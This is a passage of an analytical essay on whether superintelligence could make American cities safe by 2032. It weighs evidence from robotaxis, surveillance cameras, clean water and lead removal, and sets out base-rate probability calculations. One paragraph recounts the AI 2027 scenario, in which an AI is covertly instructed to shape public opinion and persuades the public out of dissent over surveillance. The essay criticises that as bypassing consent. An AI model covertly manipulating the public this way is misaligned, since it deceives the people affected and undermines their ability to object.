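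The company did the analysis itself, and the result depends on its estimate of how often human drivers would crash on the same roads. But that estimate would have to be badly wrong to erase a difference of that size. If cars could police a city as well as they drive, *AI 2027* would look much more plausible.

Robotaxis have done very little for road safety as a whole because there are few of them. Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, and the robotaxis' 271 million miles are less than a hundredth of one percent of that. If robotaxis drove a tenth of a city's miles, an 82% reduction would mean about 8% fewer injury crashes there. Americans own roughly 285 million vehicles, and replacing them all at a million new cars a month would take about 24 years. If one shared robotaxi could replace five private cars, it would take about five years. The factories in *AI 2027* could shorten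 either period, but the five-year estimate depends just as much on people agreeing to give up their own cars.

Regulators can restrict self-driving cars quickly. In November 2026 California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department said that three cars had driven into closed construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and that another had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

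Days later the company issued two safety recalls. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) describes one as covering closed freeway lanes and the other as covering places where a person directs traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. Waymo said that no one had reported a collision or injury connected with the closed lanes, and that it was still working on a fix for that fault.

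Supporters and critics can both cite this episode. Every car had the same fault at the same time, which would be impossible for human drivers, but one software update can also correct every car. The regulator may have been right to act before someone got hurt, but it may also have pushed passengers towards human drivers, who crash more often. Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars as an example of protecting the status quo at the expense of progress.

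Evidence also takes time to collect. American drivers kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles. A company would need about 250 million miles without a single death to show, with the usual 95% confidence, that its driverless fleet kills fewer. A fleet of 4,488 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would take about a year and a half to cover that distance. A million cars would take two and a half days, but a careful regulator would want the evidence before allowing a million cars. This constraint would remain however intelligent the cars were, although good simulations might persuade a regulator to let the fleet grow faster.

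### Which obstacles would more intelligence remove?

The obstacles that weakened earlier systems would not all respond to intelligence in the same way.

| Obstacle | Effect of much more intelligence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has time to watch screens or follow up alerts | Removes it | Copies of an AI could watch every camera, and robots could answer some calls |
| Cities buy equipment that they don't need or can't connect | Mostly removes it | Better planning would help, though another agency could still refuse to share its data |
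| Cities lack money | Removes it if rapid growth arrives | Cities would still have to win a share of the new revenue |
| Factories, pipes and buildings take time | Shortens it | Better design and supervision save time, but materials still have to arrive and set |
| Nobody knows what works | Shortens it | An AI could run one trial across hundreds of cities, but crimes would still happen at their own rate |
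| Residents distrust a system or don't use it | Shortens it somewhat | A patient adviser can explain, but people often wait to see what happens to their neighbours |
| Laws and court cases take time | Shortens the drafting and leaves the deciding | Votes, notice periods and hearings exist to give people time to object |
| People disagree about goals | Leaves it | The disagreement is about what they want |
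| Officials don't want the promised result | Leaves it or makes it worse | They would have the better tools too |

Legal limits alone can delay a technology for years. New York's speed cameras detected speeding well from the start, but nine years passed before the city could legally run them day and night in 750 school zones. A superintelligence could have shortened that wait only by persuading legislators to change the law sooner, because better cameras would have made no difference.

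Courts could even become slower. A nearly free AI lawyer would be available to a city that wants to install face recognition and to every resident who wants to stop it. If a hundred times as many people could afford to sue, judges would need AI help to keep up, and citizens would have to accept decisions that an AI had helped to write. Some delay is useful. Residents of Pasco County needed a court case to end their sheriff's home visits, and a faster system for carrying out the sheriff's wishes would have harmed more families before anyone could object.

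The disagreement over goals may be the hardest obstacle. Residents of a violent neighbourhood may want more patrols to keep them safe, while their teenage sons want to be safe from searches on the way to school. More information can correct mistaken beliefs about how often either harm occurs, but it can't settle how many wrongful stops are acceptable to prevent one shooting. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, which share the essay's title, Narayanan asks whether legitimacy comes from procedures or from competence. If competence is enough, a superintelligence that governs well has earned its authority, but if procedures matter, people will want to keep the votes and hearings that slow it down.

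Kokotajlo and colleagues get past this difficulty partly by persuasion. In their story, the company releases a superhuman AI to the public with instructions to improve public feeling about AI. According to a footnote, nobody tells the public about these instructions. Later, the AI's skill at public relations "smooths over a lot of possible dissent" about the surveillance system. This could work, since an AI more persuasive than any human might well win most arguments. But a city that becomes safe this way has not obtained its residents' consent, and many people would count that as a harm to weigh against the lower crime rate.

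A government can also override the objections quickly, as El Salvador has shown. In March 2022 its government suspended several constitutional rights, and it has since jailed more than 80,000 people, over 1% of the population. Official figures put homicides at about 18 per 100,000 people in 2021 and about 2 in 2024. The rate had already fallen from over 100 in 2015, and the official count leaves out some deaths, such as those in clashes with the police, but the drop is still very large. The government has released thousands of the prisoners, which suggests it made many mistakes.

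El Salvador shows that a violent country can become much safer within a few years, which the surveillance record might lead a forecaster to doubt. It did this without advanced AI, so intelligence was not what had been missing. A superintelligence might find a way to get the same result while jailing far fewer innocent people, which would be a gain. Whether a government would use it that way depends on who controls it.

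### Is surveillance the wrong comparison?

People who expect a great deal from superintelligence can object that cameras and sensors are an unfair comparison. Technology has transformed cities before, and clean water is the usual example. Around 1900, typhoid and other waterborne diseases killed many children in American cities. Cities then began to filter their water through sand, and in 1908 Jersey City's water company started disinfecting its water with chlorine. Chlorine was cheap, and most large cities adopted it within about a decade.

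The economists David Cutler and Grant Miller estimated in 2005 that clean water accounted for nearly half of the fall in the death rate in big American cities between 1900 and 1936, and for about three quarters of the fall in infant deaths. If they are right, one cheap technology did more for city life than everything in the surveillance record combined. Mark Anderson, Kerwin Charles and Daniel Rees corrected errors in the earlier figures and, using data from 25 cities, found that filtration cut infant deaths by only about a tenth and that clean water contributed little to the fall in total deaths. Few people doubt that clean water reduced typhoid, but researchers disagree about how much of the wider improvement came from better food, milk and housing in the same years.

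Even the lower estimate is a large benefit, and the reason fits the four-factor model. A treatment plant reaches every household on the pipe and kills the bacteria without anyone having to respond to an alert. Almost nobody in the city wanted typhoid to spread. A court case also helped in Jersey City, where the company turned to chlorine after the city sued it over impure water.

Lead is a closer comparison, because it may affect crime directly. Young children who absorb lead tend to have more trouble controlling their impulses later. The United States began removing lead from petrol in the 1970s, and the average level in young children's blood fell from about 15 micrograms per decilitre in the late 1970s to under 4 around 1990. Violent crime fell steeply in the 1990s, as those children reached their late teens. The economist Jessica Reyes estimated in 2007 that removing lead explained more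 than half of that fall. Anthony Higney, Nick Hanley and Mirko Moro later pooled 24 studies and found that publication bias had exaggerated the effect. After correcting for this, they attributed between 7 and 28% of the fall in American homicide to the decline in lead.

A cause that explains even a tenth of the fall in homicide is worth finding, and a superintelligence might find several. But the benefit of removing the poison took about twenty years to appear, because the children had to grow up. If a superintelligence removed a similar poison in 2028, the first children born without it would turn 18 in 2046. A treatment for adults who had already absorbed the poison would work sooner, if one is possible.

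The engine immobiliser, a chip that stops a car from starting without its own key, worked faster. The European Union required one in every new car from 1998. The Dutch economists Jan van Ours and Ben Vollaard compared cars from different model years and estimated that the device had cut car theft in the Netherlands by 40% or more, even after allowing for thieves who switched to older cars. That is a larger reduction in car theft than the average camera scheme achieved, and it required no police work. Immobilisers still spread only as fast as people replaced their cars.

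These examples weaken the claim that technology rarely makes cities safer. They also suggest that a superintelligence might succeed first at preventing harm directly, rather than at helping the police respond to it. Examples include products designed to be useless to thieves, roads on which drivers' mistakes are less likely to cause serious injury, and medicines for addiction. Violence between people who know each other is harder to prevent this way, because it has no obvious equivalent of the car immobiliser.

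Clean water and the removal of lead are also a biased sample, because people remember them for having worked, just as McKinsey's researchers collected the cities where software seemed to cut crime. Lead was in petrol because engineers in the 1920s had found a clever way to stop engines from knocking, and governments took half a century to begin removing it. A fair reference class of technologies that changed whole cities would include leaded petrol, along with the car, which gave people more freedom but also killed a great many people. Nobody has counted how often technologies of that breadth made cities safer within a few years, so there is no base rate for the class that may suit superintelligence best.

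## What probability should a forecaster give to cities becoming safe within a few years?

The forecast that "cities become clean and safe" can be tested only once someone defines "safe." Homicide is the best single measure, because police learn of nearly every killing, while figures for robbery and assault depend on how many victims report them. No city publishes a comparable figure for cleanliness, so only the safety part of the forecast is easy to test.

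### A claim that anyone can check

*Crime Trends in U.S. Cities* (Lopez and Boxerman, 2026) puts the average homicide rate in 35 large American cities at 10.4 per 100,000 residents in 2025. London had 97 homicides that year, or 1.1 per 100,000, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Violence crackdown drives London’s homicide rate to record low* (2026). A checkable version of the forecast is that by 2032 the average in those American cities will be no higher than London's rate was in 2025. That would give the superintelligence that arrives in April 2028 in *AI 2027* more than four years to have an effect.

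Using London's rate as the target is a judgement. New York's rate, which the University of Chicago Crime Lab (2025) calculated as 3.4 to mid-December, would be an easier target. Singapore's rate, 0.12 in 2022 according to UN figures published by its Ministry of Law, would be much harder. The forecaster also has to name the data source in advance, because the Metropolitan Police give Chicago's rate as 11.7 and the Crime Lab gives it as 14.6.

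Homicide can also fall without the streets becoming much safer. In the first half of 2026, Lopez and Boxerman found 18% fewer homicides than a year earlier, but only 2% fewer aggravated assaults and 8% more reports of domestic violence. A superintelligence that excelled at surgery could cut the homicide rate by saving people who had been shot. Leaving assaults out of the forecast therefore makes it easier to fulfil.

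### How big is the fall?

Going from 10.4 to 1.1 is a fall of 89%. The Major Cities Chiefs Association's *Violent Crime Survey* (2026) counted 5,452 homicides in 67 large American police areas in 2025, and the same percentage fall would leave about 580.

The US murder rate fell by 18.5% in 2025, the largest one-year fall since the FBI's estimates began in 1936, according to its *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026). Asher (2026), in *Summarizing a Historic 2025 Crime Report with Charts & Tables*, expects murders to fall by at least 10% in 2026 for the fourth year in a row. But the big-city rate would have to fall by 27% a year for seven years to reach London's level by 2032, and by 43% a year to reach it by 2029.

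If the rate kept falling by 18% a year, it would be about 2.6 in 2032 and would not reach London's level until 2037. AI would then need to cause only the drop from 2.6 to 1.1, which is much easier than the whole 89%. But such trends can reverse, as when the FBI's national rate rose from 4.4 in 2014 to 6.6 in 2020.

New York's rate has also fallen by about 89%, but that took 35 years. It was 30.7 in 1990, according to Kroman's *The Quietest Crime Story of the Year*. El Salvador's official rate fell about as much in three years, through mass imprisonment.

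### Seventeen cameras' worth of progress

The average camera scheme cut crime by 13%. If a city adopted n measures that each cut homicides by 13%, and their effects didn't overlap, 0.87ⁿ of its homicides would remain. Sixteen measures would bring the homicide rate from 10.4 down to 1.12, just above London's, and a seventeenth would bring it to 0.97.

The table repeats the calculation for other effect sizes. The last column assumes that each measure independently reaches half of the city's homicides.

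| Cut in the homicides that a measure reaches | Measures needed if each reaches every homicide | Measures needed if each reaches half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44 | 89 |
| 13% | 17 | 34 |
| 30% | 7 | 14 |
| 50% | 4 | 8 |

The figure of 17 measures favors the forecast, because the 13% covers all recorded crime. If each measure had the 5% effect on violence that the camera review found, a city would need 44.

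Full coverage is also an optimistic assumption, because cameras cover streets and many killings happen indoors. If half of a city's homicides happened in private places and all the measures worked only in public ones, the measures could never cut the homicide rate by more than half, however many the city bought.

The sum also does not account for overlap, although a camera and a plate reader may well deter the same cautious offender. The killings that remain after ten measures are likely to be the hardest to prevent, such as those by people who are drunk, enraged or indifferent to being caught.

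But the calculation could be too pessimistic about violence that spreads. Suppose that 100 shootings a year start on their own and that each shooting provokes, on average, half of another one. The city then has 200 shootings a year. If mediators cut that half to a quarter, the total falls by a third, to 133, even though the original 100 shootings still happen. A superintelligence that found several effects like this would need far fewer than 17 measures, and it might find one that nobody has thought of. The calculation shows only that cities can't become safe by doing more of what cameras did.

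### Starting from similar cases

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979 that forecasters should start from a base rate. Kahneman liked to illustrate the reason with a mistake of his own. He was in a group writing a school curriculum in Israel, and its members, including an expert on curricula, guessed that they would need about two years. Kahneman then asked the expert how similar teams had done, which the expert had not considered when guessing. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The group took eight years to finish its book.

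Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large projects, turned the idea into a procedure called reference class forecasting. A planner collects similar finished projects, works out how far their costs overran, and adjusts the new budget accordingly. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had found that rail projects cost 45% more than forecast on average. In 2004 the British government adopted the method in its guidance, telling railway planners to add about 40% to the budget for an even chance of staying within it, or 57% for an 80% chance.

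The method has a good record where it has been tested. In a comparison on real projects, mostly in construction, it predicted cost and duration better than the standard techniques. In a forecasting tournament funded by American intelligence agencies, training that took less than an hour and included advice to look for comparison cases made people's forecasts of world events 6 to 11% more accurate.

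But those successes came from subjects with many similar past cases. There have been no superintelligences, so a forecaster has to use the surveillance record instead, which may be the wrong reference class.

### From 19 successes to a probability

Evaluators found a clear benefit in 19 of 71 camera schemes, under counting rules that leave out mixed results. The simplest way to turn that into a probability is to suppose that, before seeing any results, every success rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely. The chance that the next scheme succeeds is then

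(19 + 1) / (71 + 2) = 20/73, or about 27%

Statisticians call this the rule of succession. The extra one and two reflect the starting assumption, and they barely affect the result when there are 71 cases. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 38%.

The 27% is the chance that an evaluation detects some benefit, which could be a modest fall in car theft around a few car parks. It would be a mistake to use it as the probability of cities becoming safe. None of the 93 schemes in the full count came close to cutting a whole city's homicides by 89%, so the same rule gives that outcome a probability of (0 + 1) / (93 + 2), or about 1%.

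Even the 1% estimate is uncertain. Most of the 93 schemes covered a few streets and could not have transformed a city even if they had worked perfectly. If a forecaster counted only three citywide programmes, none of which succeeded, the rule would give one in five, and nearly all of that would come from the starting assumption. That assumption treats a 50% success rate as just as likely as a 1% rate, which is strange for such an extreme event. The 1% is a reasonable placeholder because the arithmetic of the 17 measures also gives a very low number, but it is an assumption rather than a measurement.

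### Combining two views of superintelligence

A forecaster who isn't sure whether the record applies to superintelligence can give each possibility a weight:

P = w × p(record transfers) + (1 − w) × p(record does not)

P is the chance that cities meet the 2032 target if superintelligence arrives in 2028 and does what people want. The weight w is the chance that it affects cities as earlier tools did, by improving some steps and leaving the rest to people. The two values of p are the chances of success if it does and if it doesn't. The arguments about laws, money and robots in the previous section bear on w.

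Every input in this table is an illustration.

| Forecaster | w | p(record transfers) | p(record does not) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 3% |
| Sceptic who adopts the believer's w | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 16% |
| Sceptic who adopts the believer's p(record does not) | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.7 | 8% |
| Undecided | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 13% |
| Believer in rapid change | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.7 | 56% |

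The sceptic and the believer fully agree about what cameras and gunshot sensors achieved, but they give probabilities of 3% and 56%. Most of the gap comes from w, the weight each gives to the possibility that the record doesn't apply, which is 0.1 for the sceptic and 0.8 for the believer. The believer also rates the chance of success in that case three and a half times as high.

The 1% hardly affects the believer's forecast. Raising it to 5% would move the sceptic from 3% to about 6.5%, but the believer only from 56% to 57%. So another hundred careful camera evaluations would barely change the believer's mind, and that would be reasonable.

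The least well-supported number in the formula is p(record does not). If superintelligence is nothing like earlier technology, we can't use the record to estimate what it would do. People tend to go from "the old limits wouldn't apply" to "it would work", which amounts to setting this number to 1. But even without the old limits, a government could decline to use the technology to make cities safe, residents could refuse the surveillance, or the change could take fifteen years. A believer who has considered these possibilities might still say 0.7, but should be able to explain why.

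The formula also leaves out partial success. Superintelligence might only halve homicide, which would be a huge benefit but would still miss the target. Halving is far more plausible. In 30 cities for which Lopez and Boxerman had data, the homicide rate for the first half of the year fell by 51% between 2022 and 2026, with no superintelligence involved.

### Arrival, control and delay

The 56% takes for granted that superintelligence arrives in 2028. A forecast for 2032 also depends on when it arrives, if it does, and on how long the benefits take to follow. This is how the believer might work it out, again with invented numbers:

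| Year superintelligence arrives | Chance of arriving then | Chance that cities meet the target in 2032 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 30% | 56% | 16.8% |
| 2029 | 20% | 40% | 8.0% |
| 2030 | 15% | 25% | 3.8% |
| 2031 | 10% | 10% | 1.0% |
| Later or never | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | about 30% |

The values in the third column fall because a later arrival leaves less time for factories, laws and habits to change. Delay alone can therefore make the dated forecast wrong, even if superintelligence does eventually make cities safe. Kokotajlo and colleagues add in a footnote that they expect the world to keep transforming, much more dramatically, by 2035 or so. That expectation could prove right even if the 2032 forecast is wrong.

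The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* also requires people to keep control of the AI. If the believer gave that an even chance, the 30% would fall to 15%. A sceptic with the same views about arrival, delay and control would end up below 1%.

A forecaster who gives a 15% chance of safe cities by 2032 might doubt that superintelligence will arrive soon but expect great benefits once it does, or might expect it next year and doubt that it can do much for cities. Readers can't tell which from the number alone. If superintelligence arrived tomorrow, only a forecaster with the first view would change their forecast much.

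### Isn't this false precision?

Because the inputs to this calculation are guesses, it is better to report a range than a precise figure. Nobody can know that w is 0.6 and not 0.5, so a forecaster who reported 12.6% for the undecided case would be claiming more precision than anyone has. If w could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9 and p(record does not) anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5, P runs from 3% to 26%.

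A forecaster who leaves out the numbers is still guessing. Someone who calls safe cities "a real possibility" has also weighed the record against the promise of superintelligence, but nobody else can see how. In 1951 the CIA analyst Sherman Kent helped write an estimate that called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When he later asked the colleagues who had agreed to that wording what odds they had had in mind, their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

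Some evidence also suggests that fine distinctions in probability make forecasts more accurate. When researchers rounded several hundred thousand forecasts from a geopolitical tournament into a few broad categories like those that intelligence agencies use, the forecasts became less accurate. But those questions mostly resolved within months, and the forecasters had practice and feedback. Neither is true of forecasts about life after superintelligence, so the result is weak support for giving a precise probability that cities will become safe within a few years.

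A better reason to write down the inputs is that doing so exposes mistakes. Anyone who gives safe cities by 2032 a 90% probability has to give at least 90% each to superintelligence arriving in time, people controlling it, and the benefits coming quickly. Few people who confidently predict safe cities would accept all three probabilities.

### What should change w?

A forecaster can use odds to update w, the probability that the record transfers, just as for a base rate. Observing an event that is three times as likely if the record doesn't transfer would cut the sceptic's odds from nine to one to three to one, lowering w from 0.9 to 0.75 and raising P from 3% to about 6%. Equally strong evidence in the other direction would raise the believer's w from 0.2 to 0.43 and lower P from 56% to 40%.

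Several things could happen in the next few years that would justify an update of roughly this kind:

- Robotaxis drive a large share of the miles in some city, and injuries on all its roads fall by about as much as the company's own crash figures imply. This would lower w, because it would show a benefit surviving the move from a small fleet to a whole city.
- A police force gives AI the whole job of deciding where officers go and following up what they find, and a randomised trial finds fewer people shot. If a second city gets the same result, w should fall a good deal further.
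- AI keeps multiplying the number of new apps while people's total use of new apps stays flat. This would raise w, since it is the pattern of more output without more benefit that the surveillance record is full of.
- Some government uses AI to cut the time it takes to approve a housing scheme or hear a court case from years to weeks, and the people affected accept the decisions. That would lower w more than any new police tool could, because slow institutions are the obstacle that intelligence seems least able to remove.
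- Cities that buy far better cameras and software in 2027 and 2028 do no better than similar cities that don't. This would raise w a little, though believers could fairly reply that the tools were still not superintelligent.

New records on AI benchmarks should not change w much. Sceptics and believers both assume that superintelligence arrives, so a more capable model is about equally likely on either view. Such a model is good evidence that superintelligence will arrive earlier, so it belongs in the other table.

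Another year of falling homicide should not, by itself, change a forecaster's probability much. The Major Cities Chiefs Association counted 2,162 homicides in the first half of 2026, down from 2,611 a year earlier. People may credit AI if the fall continues as the models improve, but in ABC News' *Homicides dropped 18.1% in 2025 to the lowest rate since 1956* (2026), Adam Gelb, who heads the Council on Criminal Justice, said that the cause of the 2025 drop was "about as clear as a glass of milk". A forecaster would learn more if homicide rates fell faster in cities that gave a lot of work to AI early than in well-matched cities that waited.
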